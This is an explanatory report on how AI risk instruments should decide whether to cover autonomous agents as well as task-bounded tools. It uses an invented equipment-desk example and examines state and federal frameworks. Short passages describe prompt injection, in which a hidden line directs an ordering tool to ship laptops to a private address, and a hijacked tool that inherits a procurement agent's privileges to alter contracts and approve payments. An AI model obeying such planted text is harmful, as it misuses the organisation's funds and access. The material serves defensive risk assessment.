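# Setting the scope of AI risk assessments: human use for bounded tasks versus autonomous agents

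## What a risk instrument's scope decides

A risk instrument is a document that an organisation uses to rate or control the risk of using artificial intelligence (AI). It can be a questionnaire, a table that sorts systems into risk tiers, a list of required controls, or guidance for the people who validate models before launch. Its scope clause states which systems and uses the instrument covers, which it leaves out, and why. Some scope clauses run to a page, while others are one line on the cover sheet and leave the reader to work out the rest from the questions.

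Many risk instruments assume task-bounded human use, in which a person starts each task, the system returns an output, and nothing else changes until the person acts on it. This assumption fits a chatbot or a drafting tool, but not an agent. Definitions of an agent differ, but as a starting point, it is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools in pursuit of a goal, with some steps that no person individually directs. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, illustrates the difference with an example from customer service: a generative system can answer a question about the status of an order, while an agent can work with other software to process a return.

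The technical step from a model that people use for bounded tasks to an autonomous agent is small. A language model, the kind of software behind a chatbot, only produces text. In an agent, the program around the model picks out text in a set format and executes it as a command. This command, known as a tool call, makes other software do something, such as send a message or change a record.

The question of scope has become pressing because organisations are now starting to adopt agents. More than half of US federal agencies are planning agent pilots and fewer than a third have an oversight framework in place, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, a trade-press article whose figures are second-hand and best taken as rough. Governments have started to write guidance specifically for agents. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI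 Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, followed in May. Still, most business use of AI appears to be for bounded tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports from a US Census Bureau survey that about 18% of firms use AI, that 66% of those firms use it solely to augment tasks, and that writing or editing is the most common use of generative AI by their workers (85%). Only about one business in ten responded, and "augment" doesn't mean quite the same as "task-bounded". The older instruments probably still suit most of the uses they are applied to, but problems arise when a system starts out doing bounded tasks and later becomes an autonomous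 agent.

### The equipment desk

In an invented example, a public agency's equipment desk, which supplies staff with laptops, headsets and chairs, at first uses an AI tool to draft replies. When a staff member asks whether a new colleague may have a second monitor, a clerk gives a language model the question and the agency's published purchasing rules. The model drafts a reply, and the clerk reads, corrects and sends it. If something needs ordering, the clerk enters the order in the purchasing system by hand. The agency assessed this tool with its AI questionnaire, which covers accuracy, personal data, staff training and whether a person checks the output. The agency rated the tool low risk and approved it.

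A year later the same model reads requests as they arrive, updates the tickets and places orders with suppliers. The vendor and the tool's name in the agency's register have not changed, but someone now has to decide whether the old approval still holds.

The risk of using a model can change even when the model does not. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026), which proposes a way to classify engineering uses of language models, explains that risk is not a fixed property of the model but comes from the context of use and the depth of integration.

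Two properties of the desk's tool can change independently. Action authority is what a system may change, from nothing (read-only) to completing transactions. Autonomy level is how much it does without a person directing or approving each step. The drafting assistant has no action authority, while the later version can spend money. The agency could still require a clerk to approve every order the later version places, or it could let a read-only tool search old tickets all night unsupervised. IMDA makes the same distinction between an agent's "action-space" and its autonomy.

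Scoring schemes do not always keep impact and autonomy separate. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for financial firms, scores impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. It gives read-only retrieval an impact score of 1, recommendations to a human decision-maker with consequential authority a 5, and direct write access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation a 10. The last benchmark mixes the two properties, because human confirmation is a matter of autonomy. The three cases are still in a sensible order, and the desk's tool has moved up it.

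### One wrong quantity, two paths

Suppose a team leader writes that four new starters need headsets, and mentions in passing that the team now has 40 people. The model confuses the two numbers.

In the drafting version, the error follows the output path, so it can cause harm only if a person acts on the output. The draft reply wrongly confirms 40 headsets. The clerk may notice this when comparing the draft with the request, when typing the quantity into the purchasing system, or when the total appears on the screen. Until the clerk submits the order, the mistake takes a minute to correct. If the clerk misses it every time, 40 headsets arrive. Having a person on the output path therefore doesn't guarantee against harm, since a clerk in a hurry will copy a number without checking it.

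In the ordering version, the error follows the action path, where the system's own action does the harm. The model issues a tool call to the purchasing system with an item code and the quantity 40. The purchasing system checks that the command is well formed, that the account has permission to buy, and that the sum is under the limit. All three checks pass, and the order goes out. A second tool call writes "40 headsets ordered" into the ticket and closes it. The ticket now matches the order, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake. Only the original request would reveal it, and it may go unnoticed until someone opens the boxes.

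The error can also spread. IMDA describes a similar case in supply chains, in which one agent invents an inventory figure and agents further down the line reorder too much or too little stock. At the equipment desk, the error would spread if a forecasting tool read the closed tickets. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that an agent can also repeat a mistake before human processes detect it, and at a scale that is hard to undo.

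Some arithmetic makes the difference plain. If the desk handles *N* orders a month, the model gets the quantity wrong in a share *e* of them, and the clerk catches a share *c* of the errors, then the number of wrong orders is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

With 500 orders a month, an error rate *e* of 1% and a clerk who catches four errors in five, one wrong order goes through each month, compared with five without the clerk. These figures are made up, and real clerks may catch far fewer errors. A test of the model's accuracy measures *e*, which is the same with or without the clerk, so a questionnaire that relies on accuracy will give both versions the same score.

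The clerk's check is human review, which means a person checks an output or a proposed action before it takes effect. Reading the logs the next morning is after-the-fact review, not human review, and it saves the agency money only if the supplier still accepts a cancellation.

Some dangers on the action path come from deliberate manipulation. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the system reads, and the system treats it as an instruction. A line hidden in an equipment request might direct the tool to ship ten laptops to a private address. The drafting version would then produce an odd draft, while the ordering version could cause a shipment. The usual precaution is least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its task needs. Here, that might mean letting the tool order only catalogue items for delivery to the agency's own buildings.

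The risk template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) can help an assessor decide which path a system is on. The assessor identifies where a model output becomes a decision, where a decision becomes an action, and who adopts each. For the drafting assistant, the clerk adopts both, but the project team may be unable to name anyone for the ordering agent.

### What the clause fixes

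A scope clause determines which systems are assessed, and small differences in wording matter. In 2024, US federal agencies had to flag AI uses that could affect rights or safety if the uses "control or significantly influence" outcomes. In 2025, the test became whether the AI was "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years' inventories. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept their status and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of those 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses were flagged in 2025 but not in 2024.

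A flagged use brings duties with it, among them information about testing before deployment, impact assessment and monitoring. A downgraded one does not. (One should not make too much of the duties, though: Brookings also found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. Being in scope is not the same as getting a proper assessment.)

The clause also determines which questions apply to a system. The equipment desk's first questionnaire covers accuracy and personal data. The template in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which is for "every system that acts", instead covers who delegated the system's authority; what limits it has on steps, spending and time; which actions are reversible, and by what command; who can switch it off; and who answers for an action outside its remit. These questions would not have made much sense for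 a tool that only drafts replies, but their answers are the main thing an approver needs to know about a tool with a purchasing account.

Finally, the scope clause determines what an approval covers. An approval applies to one system, in one use, with the permissions it had when it was assessed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent that shows what can happen when people assume an approval covers more. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The initial evaluation may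 have been adequate for the system as it was then.

For this reason an instrument needs scope triggers, which are changes in a system or its use that end the existing assessment and require assessors to ask the scope question again. The same template has one in its opening line, which requires completion before deployment "and on every change of authority". At the equipment desk, such a change occurred when the tool received a purchasing account.

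### Too wide and too narrow

If the scope is too wide, a system is rated on questions that don't cover its dangers. For example, the agency's scope clause might include "all AI systems" while every question is about the quality of text. The ordering agent would then pass, and the next official to read the form on file would take it as evidence that the agent is safe.

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) gives one measure of how much an ill-fitting instrument can miss, comparing three inventory formats for AI systems across 13 agents. A format like a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a program) exposed 10.5% of the applicable risk categories, a similar format for AI components exposed 20.9%, and the paper's own format exposed 100%. The last figure is close to circular because the same people drew up the categories and the format, and the two low figures also depend on those categories.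 It is still believable that the component lists miss more than the paper's format does. A component list can show that the equipment desk's tool contains a certain model, but not that the tool is allowed to buy things. GAO similarly says that many existing evaluation methods are not appropriate for agents because they do not account for how agents interact with other systems around them.

A scope that is too narrow leaves a system unassessed. Suppose the clause covers "tools that generate content for staff". The ordering agent generates orders, so it falls outside the clause. Leaving it out is acceptable if another instrument covers it. If none does, the agency has assessed the tool that could only write drafts but allowed the agent that can spend money to operate without an assessment.

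Gaps of this kind seem to be common, although most of the evidence comes from people reading frameworks rather than counting unassessed systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) argues that generic AI governance frameworks may not be able to bring agents into scope, either because they are voluntary or because of when they came out. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for AI audits, finds few strong links between its agent category and existing frameworks, apart from a handful that emerged in 2025 and 2026. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) claims that the EU AI Act and the main US and international standards do not refer to agents or autonomous AI systems at all. This is overstated for the EU AI Act, whose definition of an AI system expressly mentions varying levels of autonomy. A law about "AI systems" also covers agents whether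 or not it uses the term, and the danger is then that the assessment questions do not fit them.

An agent that falls outside the AI questionnaire may still be subject to other controls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to handle AI security within their established cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. A purchasing system also has spending limits and access rules. These controls help, but a spending limit did not help in the case of the 40 headsets, and the agencies caution that governance mechanisms designed for human actors do not always translate to autonomous agents.

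Applying an assessment too widely is probably harder to detect than applying it too narrowly, because an auditor can notice that an assessment is missing, but an unsuitable one still produces a signed form. The same clause can lead to either error. If the agency's clause covers "all uses of generative AI by staff", one official may reason that the ordering agent is still the staff's drafting tool with a few extra functions, and give it the same low rating. Another may reason that no member of staff is using the agent when it places an order overnight, and file no assessment.

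## Finding what an existing instrument assumes about its user

When a scope clause leaves it open whether an instrument covers an agent, the questions and rating criteria usually show what kind of use the drafters had in mind. Drafters rarely write this assumption down, so a reader has to work it out from the wording. Five questions help:

1. What unit does the instrument assess? It could be a model, a product, a purchase, a use, or a system together with the accounts it holds.
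2. How do the drafters expect harm to happen? If every risk passes through a person who reads, believes or relies on something, they were thinking only of the output path.
3. Who checks the output, and does the check come before the output takes effect?
4. Do the drafters expect the system to stay as it was on the day of approval?
5. Does anyone have to state what the system is permitted to change?

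A quick test is to fill in the instrument twice, once for the equipment desk's drafting assistant and once for the ordering agent, and mark the answers that differ. If none of the answers that set the rating differ, the rating can't reflect the difference between the two systems. Separating the criteria that set the rating from the suggested safeguards helps because an agency can ignore a suggestion without changing the rating.

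Three government documents show how this works in practice. The State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) is the first version of a guide for the state's executive agencies. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), or SIMM 5305-F, is a form that state bodies complete when they buy, renew or build a generative AI tool. The oldest of the three is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, after its subtitle, or AI 600-1. It is a voluntary companion to the institute's general AI risk framework of 2023, which both states cite. It is useful here mainly as a record of how careful drafters thought about generative AI in 2024.

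### The unit of assessment

Oregon assesses each use of AI through an AI Use Form, which agencies complete as part of their request for IT funding. The form has questions about the risks of "this particular use case", the measures against them, and the plans for testing and monitoring. This suits agents fairly well, since the risk depends on the use as well as the model. Apart from a few pre-approved products, such as Microsoft's Copilot Chat, agencies need central approval for all use of "generative or agentic" AI, whether they buy it or build it, so an Oregon official couldn't argue that the ordering agent falls outside the framework. However, the first question on the form is only about the risks of "Gen AI".

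California's form is closer to an assessment of a product. The first five questions cover the vendor, the product's name, the model and version, the licence tier and the method of delivery. The official then describes the current business process from end to end and explains which parts the tool will support and what it will replace, enhance or introduce. The remaining questions are about safeguards, features the agency will switch off, and staff training.

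For the equipment desk, the first five answers are the same for both versions of the tool. Only the free-text description of the process can show the difference, and an official who wrote "helps the desk deal with equipment requests" would be describing either version accurately. The form defines generative AI as a system that can generate synthetic content such as text, images, video and audio. The ordering agent meets this definition because it runs on a language model, but the definition doesn't mention placing orders. The document mentions only human agents, to whom a chatbot should pass difficult conversations.

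NIST also defines generative AI by the content it produces, but its unit of assessment is wider. NIST says risks may exist at the level of a model, a system, a particular use or a whole ecosystem, and organisations can adapt their measurements accordingly. An assessor could fit an agent into this scheme, but the profile's list of risks is more of a problem for assessing agents.

### The route to harm

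In NIST's profile, the risk from confabulation, its term for false output, arises when users believe false content and then act on it or pass it on. In the profile's example, a model incorrectly summarizes a patient's records, leading a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis. Most of the twelve risk categories likewise concern information that people see, such as hateful content, leaked personal data and disinformation. Another category covers poor interaction between people and AI, including over-reliance and emotional attachment, so it also assumes a human user.

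The profile's security pages are an exception. They explain prompt injection and report that researchers had already used it to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely. So some evidence of harm through a system's actions already existed in 2024. The profile also includes "autonomous agents" in a list of security threats, between reverse engineering and the theft of models. This placement suggests that the entry refers to agents that might attack an organisation's system, so it offers little help to an organisation that runs its own agent.

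NIST's profile covers risks for which evidence existed at the time and explicitly leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". The working group behind it also concentrated on four topics: governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. These limits were reasonable in July 2024, but a reader in 2026 can't conclude that a risk is small from its absence from the list. NIST promised revisions as the field and the evidence developed, so it's worth checking for a later edition before relying on the 2024 text.

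California takes part of its account of harm from FIPS 199, a federal standard for rating information systems. The official rates the possible impact of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The integrity rating concerns "unauthorized modification or destruction of information". This would not cover the order for 40 headsets, because the agent had permission to place it, even though the order was wrong. An honest official thinking about hackers might well answer "low".

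A different approach is to start from the kind of thing a system produces. Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025), in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*, set out the thinking behind a recommended practice that a working group at IEEE, the engineers' professional body, was then developing. They sort AI output into four types:

- perception-level information, such as a faked video
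- knowledge-level information, such as an answer to a factual question
- decisions and action plans, such as medical advice or the approval of a loan
- control tokens, such as a password or a sequence of commands, which can open a system or set off an action

Each type has its own harms and division of responsibility. For knowledge, the main harm is a bad decision based on false information, and users should verify important information. For control tokens, the harms include security breaches and unauthorised actions. If an AI system is connected to system controls, the organisation deploying it should strictly limit its autonomy and review its actions before they reach real systems.

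An assessor who used this scheme at the equipment desk would get different answers for the two versions. The drafting assistant produces knowledge and perhaps advice. The ordering agent also issues tool calls, which the scheme calls control tokens. The assessor would learn less from the two states' rating criteria.

The mistaken order for 40 headsets still fits awkwardly. Tong and colleagues treat control tokens as a matter of security and privacy, and the order breaches neither. The assessor would also have to class it as an action plan, where financial loss is a listed harm, which is allowed because the types can overlap. Throughout, Tong and colleagues also describe AI systems as tools that extend human agency, treat a system's decision as an input to a human or organisational process, and assume that a user decides whether to act on the output. They leave to future work the question of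 whether agents that act autonomously need further categories. A disclaimer adds that the paper is not an IEEE standard and gives only its authors' views. A category for commands is useful, but an instrument that has one may still assume that someone reads the commands before they are carried out.

### The check on the output

In California, a human check can change the rating. The overall risk level is the highest of three ratings, for the impact of a security breach, the type of data and the use. The main criteria are roughly these:

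- Low covers tools that touch no personal or confidential data and play no part in decisions. It also covers tools that support decisions, provided a qualified expert verifies the output against the original data source.
- Moderate covers the same support for decisions without the expert's verification. Tools that lead to decisions in public programmes, and public-facing or mission-critical systems, are also here.
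- High covers personal or confidential data and decisions that affect public safety.

For a tool that supports internal decisions, the expert's check therefore makes a difference of one full level. If the result is Moderate or High, the official goes on to a second part with twenty mandatory safeguards. The first requires the workflow to include human verification of the output's accuracy. The form defines human verification as review of the output by one or more people "before it is used or implemented", so review after use would not count.

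Both versions of the equipment desk's tool would probably be rated High because requests contain staff names and perhaps telephone numbers, which the form counts as personal information. Confidential procurement data would have the same effect. The risk level therefore doesn't distinguish the assistant from the agent, but the mandatory verification does, because on a strict reading it rules out an agent that places orders without asking anyone. A determined official could get round this requirement by marking it "not applicable" on the checklist and arguing that an order is not the sort of output whose "accuracy and factuality" a person verifies. But the official would have to make that argument to the California Department of Technology, which goes through the safeguards with the agency.

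Oregon makes review a condition of its lower tier, in the words "appropriate human review, including by a qualified subject matter expert if needed". It does not define "appropriate". It does require agencies to evaluate and specify the review process for each use, so the definition becomes the agency's job. (Whether people who review AI output actually catch its errors is an empirical matter, which the section on human review takes up.)

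### Change after approval

California also has a scope trigger, which requires an agency to submit a new form if it later enables generative AI features beyond those it described. This would catch a vendor's update that adds an ordering function. It might miss the change at the equipment desk if the AI product already had that function and an administrator only created an account for it in the purchasing system, because the tool would have no new feature. Its owners could still notice the change in the second part of the form, where they explain how they will verify that the risk level has not changed. The examples there are changes to "use, data, privacy, cost". A purchasing account is arguably a change of use, but listing permissions by name there would be safer.

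In Oregon, every agency must state on the AI Use Form what would trigger further testing or a new risk evaluation. The answer's usefulness depends on who writes it. If the equipment desk had listed only "a new version of the model" when it proposed the drafting assistant, giving the assistant a purchasing account would not have triggered either one. Higher-risk uses will probably also need a monitoring plan with triggers for changes in the model or the process, although the state is still working out the details. Pre-approved products don't need the form, so if one of them gained the ability to act, the agency would depend on the state's separate policy for those products to catch the change.

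NIST came close to the general idea by suggesting that organisations set up warning systems to detect when they are using a model in a new domain, where earlier assumptions "may no longer hold". But the equipment desk still handles equipment requests, so its domain has not changed.

### Permissions

Many instruments mention access controls, and it helps to check whose access they control. California's common safeguards include least privilege, meaning limits on which staff may use the AI tool and see its outputs. Limits on the model itself appear later, under code analysis and development tools. The sample safeguards there include restricting the model's access to internal services, enforcing privilege control over its access to back-end systems, and treating it "as any other user". This would be good advice for an agent with a purchasing account, but an official at the equipment desk would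 more likely look under "Chatbots" or "Content Creation Tools", where none of it appears.

Oregon puts its version under data security, where every agency can find it. The potential safeguards there, which agencies "may choose to deploy", include restricting tool permissions and the scope of connectors, which link an AI tool to other systems, and testing any agent workflow for prompt injection. Elsewhere, the list includes deciding who has the authority to pause an AI use or roll it back. These are the right controls for the ordering agent, but none of the criteria that place a system in a tier depends on what the system can do. The extent of the agent's permissions therefore has no effect on how much scrutiny it gets.

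NIST listed factors for organisations to consider when defining risk tiers, including unreliable decision-making and dependencies between generative AI and other IT systems. Dependencies do not quite capture permissions, since the drafting assistant may depend on purchasing rules that it cannot change. In its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NIST recommended monitoring which data and tools AI systems can access, which would also suit a tool that orders headsets.

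### The equipment desk in Oregon's table

In Oregon's three-row table, a use is lower-risk if it involves only data at Levels 1 or 2 of the state's four sensitivity levels, has an internal audience, and has appropriate human review. It is higher-risk if it has a public audience, involves Level 3 data, affects rights or safety, or involves certain kinds of processing, such as emotion recognition. The third row, "Not allowed", covers Level 4 data and "Decision-making without appropriate human review".

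Suppose that the equipment requests contain only Level 1 or 2 data and that only staff use the tool.

| Criterion | Drafting assistant | Ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Level 1 or 2 | Level 1 or 2 |
| Audience | Internal | Internal (suppliers receive the orders, but they are hardly "the public") |
| Effect on rights or safety | None | None |
| Human review | A clerk reads every draft before sending it | Depends on what counts as "appropriate" |
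| Result | Lower-risk | Lower-risk or not allowed |

One entry in this table is open to dispute, because Oregon's list of rights-impacting uses includes evaluating "a person's eligibility for a service or good", and a second monitor is a good. A literal reading would make both versions higher-risk. The drafters probably had more serious decisions in mind, since the neighbouring entries are about employment, education and law enforcement, but an agency would do well to ask the state's IT office.

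If that entry doesn't apply, the agent's classification depends on what counts as "appropriate" review. An official who has a clerk approve each order before it goes out can fairly call the review appropriate, which makes the agent lower-risk, like the assistant. Another official might have a clerk read the order log every Friday and call that appropriate too. The agent is then still lower-risk, and the agency only has to complete the AI Use Form as part of its funding request. A third might hold that nobody can appropriately review spending after the money has gone. On that view, the agent makes decisions without appropriate review, and the agency is not allowed to use it.

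None of these readings puts the agent in the higher-risk tier, where the state's chief information officer must sign off and Oregon plans to require a detailed testing plan and an incident plan. The features that place a system in that tier concern data, audience, rights, safety and certain kinds of processing, not authority to act. A public-facing chatbot that can only answer questions therefore gets more scrutiny than an internal agent that can spend money, provided someone has called the agent's review appropriate.

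Other parts of the document don't make the meaning clear. Its examples of lower-risk uses include intrusion prevention, spam filtering and malware detection. These tools commonly block traffic or quarantine files without waiting for a person, which suggests that appropriate review need not mean approval of every action. But the suggested safeguards include not treating AI outputs as authoritative without human review, and not using AI to bypass established approval processes. If the agency's purchasing rules already require a person to approve each order, the second safeguard would mean that a person must also approve each order made with AI.

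The rows also leave a small gap. An agent that only updates tickets, with nobody reviewing the updates, fails the condition for lower-risk and has none of the features of higher-risk. It is forbidden only if updating a ticket counts as decision-making.

Oregon's framework still deserves considerable credit. Its ban on decisions without appropriate review applies regardless of the data or audience, and many officials would find it enough to stop an unsupervised ordering agent. The framework names agentic AI in its scope and requires agencies to specify how review will work before they can claim to have it. The state also presents the framework as a first version, meant for low-risk uses, with more to follow over the coming months and years. It would meet most of the equipment desk's remaining needs if it also stated when review has to come before the action and added a tier criterion based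 on what the system may change.

### Assumptions and missing questions

The table below lists assumptions to look for in an instrument written with human users in mind. The last column gives the question an assessor would have to add before using the instrument on an agent.

| Assumption | Feature of an agent that breaks it | Missing question |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the product and a description of its use are enough to identify what needs assessing. | The same product can gain tools and accounts while its name and general purpose stay the same. | Which tools and accounts does the system use, and what can it do through each? |
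| Harm happens when a person believes or relies on an output. | A tool call takes effect whether or not anyone has read it. | What happens if the output is wrong and nobody reads it? |
| A harmful change is an unauthorised one. | An agent can make a wrong change with valid permission. | What is the worst the system could do within its permissions? |
| Someone checks the output before it has any effect. | An agent can act first and leave people to read the log. | Which actions need a person's approval beforehand, and which of the others can someone reverse? |
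| The system stays the same unless the vendor adds a feature. | An administrator of another system can extend what the agent is able to do. | Which changes to permissions, tools or approval steps end this assessment? |
| Access control is about the people who use the tool. | The agent has access of its own. | What may the system read, change and spend, and under whose account? |

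## Deciding whether a system is an agent

An assessor needs those missing questions only for agents, and so has to decide whether a system is one. Under almost any published test, the version of the equipment desk system that places orders is an agent, and the version that only drafts replies is not. People disagree about the systems in between, where the tests give different answers because some measure what a system does to the outside world, others how it works internally, and others how much its user is involved.

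### Effects on the outside world

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked developers and security researchers for advice on securing agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes agent systems as "capable of planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". Such a system has at least one generative model, plus software that gives the model tools and lets it take "a range of discretionary actions". The centre limited its request to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots and systems that look up documents before answering, unless someone had set them up to act autonomously.

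According to the legal commentary on Mondaq, the practical dividing line is whether a system has authority to act. An assessor can check this by looking at the accounts the system holds.

The definition's weak point is that NIST does not define "autonomous". If a clerk approves every order, it isn't obvious that the orders are autonomous actions. The rest of the document suggests that the system is still an agent, because it lists approvals for consequential actions among the possible controls on agent systems. The word "capable" also suggests this, since a setting that makes a system wait for approval doesn't remove the capability.

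The definition comes from a consultation and is not binding. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread agreement among respondents that basic cyber security principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting.

### Six properties

Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz offer a test based on how a system works. It comes from their book on agents in law and finance, which they wrote partly with AI, as Molander reports in *Chicago-Kent Professor Daniel Martin Katz Co-Authors New Book*. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* sets out the six properties:

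- **Goal:** the system pursues an objective.
- **Perception:** it receives information from its environment.
- **Action:** it can affect its environment.
- **Iteration:** it repeats the cycle of perceiving and acting.
- **Adaptation:** it changes its behaviour in response to feedback.
- **Termination:** it has a defined stopping condition.

A system that lacks any one of the first three is "non-agentic". One with those three has "minimal agency", and one with all six is an "agentic system". The drafting assistant has a goal and perceives the request, but it changes nothing, so it is non-agentic. The ordering agent has all six if it reads the supplier's answer, tries another item when the first is out of stock, and stops when it has closed the ticket.

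Much of the test's value comes from the last three properties. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, similarly emphasizes a closed loop, in which a system uses the result of one action to choose the next. Its definition excludes single calls to a model, static document retrieval and fixed scripts. A loop makes a system harder to assess because nobody can list its actions in advance.

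The lower threshold includes too many systems. A thermostat, for example, has minimal agency because it has a goal, perceives the temperature and acts on the heating. The test also leaves out the size of the action and whether a person approves it. An agent that books meeting rooms and one that can delete the payroll records may both have all six properties.

The TrustX paper describes adaptation in one place as a response to user feedback and in another as a response to feedback in general. A system that changes course after an error message, but never after a user's complaint, meets only the second description. An organisation that adopts the test should choose one description.

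### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by how far their developers designed them to operate without the user. Its five levels are named after the user's role. The paper illustrates them with a hypothetical agent, with the same model and tools at every level, that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

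| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent agree a plan and divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and consults the user about which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable. The user can ask for changes but may not be able to take over. |
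| 4 | Approver | The agent picks its own sources and data. It involves the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read the activity logs or switch the agent off, and nothing else. |

The rows differ only in how the work is divided, so the level reflects a design decision, not how capable the model is.

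The idea of levels comes from older automation scales, first for remotely operated undersea equipment and later for self-driving cars. The driving scale added the often-forgotten qualification that a level holds only under stated operating conditions. A car that drives itself on a dry motorway may not do so in snow. Feng and colleagues include a similar qualification in their proposal for "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A new tool that could alter a database would invalidate the certificate. By the same logic, an entry of "level 4" on a form is incomplete unless it also states what the level covers, as in "level 4 for catalogue orders from internal tickets".

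The scheme's "user" may be another AI system, so a risk assessor could wrongly assume that an agent with an approver has a human approver.

The other feature is the proposed method of measurement, in which testers would run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then increase user involvement until it reached a pass mark. The involvement it needed would determine its level. Suppose the pass mark is 95%, and the ordering agent gets 90% of orders right alone and 97% when a clerk approves them. The method would place it at level 4. If the agency lets it run with nobody involved, it operates at level 5 and falls short of the pass mark. Feng and colleagues present the method as an early idea. It may suit developers who want to know how much help an agent needs, but a risk instrument should record how the organisation actually runs the system.

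### Authority and autonomy as separate entries

Action authority and autonomy level can each be low or high, which gives four combinations.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low authority** | The drafting assistant, which works only when a clerk gives it a request | A read-only tool that searches old tickets all night for duplicate requests |
| **High authority** | An ordering agent that waits for a clerk to approve each order | An ordering agent that places orders overnight with nobody watching |

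Feng and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, using "agency" for what an agent's tools allow it to do. Their example of low agency with high autonomy is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, doing large numbers of sums without supervision.

A combined score hides whether a system rates high on authority or on autonomy. Suppose an instrument scores each from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. The overnight search tool, with low authority and high autonomy, scores 1 × 3 = 3, and the ordering agent with a clerk scores 3 × 1 = 3. The search tool could reach 9 if a purchasing administrator gave it an account with full buying rights, and the ordering agent could reach 9 if the desk's manager switched off the clerk's approvals during a busy week. An assessor who has only the number 3 can't tell which of these changes to guard against.

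The two properties also call for different controls. Permissions limit the worst a system can do, while approval steps affect the chance that someone stops it. But an approval step may provide little protection. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself may look more dangerous than one that needs a user's sign-off, but that the risks are similar if signing off takes only a click.

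Even schemes meant to separate autonomy from authority can mix them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy independently of permission to act, but the lowest two of its five levels (A0 to A4) are about authority. A0 systems only observe, and A1 systems can analyse and recommend but cannot themselves cause a consequential effect. The overnight search tool would be at A1, near the bottom, although nobody supervises it. The higher levels are more useful here because they separate an agent that needs approval before each consequential action (A2) from one that acts alone within set limits (A3).

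Mondaq advises organisations to write down an agent's permitted tools, data sources and prohibited actions, along with which actions need human approval, which can run under supervision and what triggers escalation. The first three items describe the agent's authority and the last three describe its autonomy, so a form with one box for each would cover them all.

### Six hard cases

The table below applies the tests to six systems that assessors are likely to argue about. In these examples, the coding assistant runs commands on a developer's computer, reads the results and tries again if something fails, and a language model writes the emails in the fixed workflow. The autonomy levels are for agents, so they fit the chatbot, the summariser and the workflow slightly less well.

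| System | Agent under the NIST centre's definition? | Six properties | Autonomy level | Action authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that searches documents | No | Non-agentic | 1 | None |
| Coding assistant that asks before each command | Yes, on the likelier reading | Agentic system | 1 or 2 | High: whatever the developer's account allows |
| The same assistant with approvals switched off | Yes | Agentic system | 4 or 5 | High, unchanged |
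| Nightly summariser with no write access | No | Non-agentic | 5 | None |
| Fixed workflow that sends emails | Probably not | Minimal agency | 5 | Limited: sends messages |
| Research agent that only reads the web | Not within the narrower scope | Depends on whether fetching a page is an action | 4 or 5 if it works alone | None |

A coding assistant whose developer approves every command belongs at level 1 or 2, depending on who does the planning, because Feng and colleagues say that an agent which must consult its user before each action has a low level of autonomy. An assessor who goes by the role name "approver" will place it at level 4, which is at least two levels too high. At level 4, the user deals only with blockers and with actions that need sign-off.

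When the developer turns off approvals, only the autonomy level changes. An agency whose scope clause relies on either of the other tests would have no reason to reassess the system, even though the developer has removed the last check before a command runs.

The nightly summariser is fairly harmless, but its autonomy level makes it look alarming. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that programs that run without prompting are old, and that agents are new in combining persistence, autonomy, goals and an open environment in one general-purpose system. If the agency sent every level 5 system to a senior committee, the committee would spend its time on a tool that can't change any records. People may still rely on a wrong summary, but an ordinary questionnaire about accuracy covers that risk.

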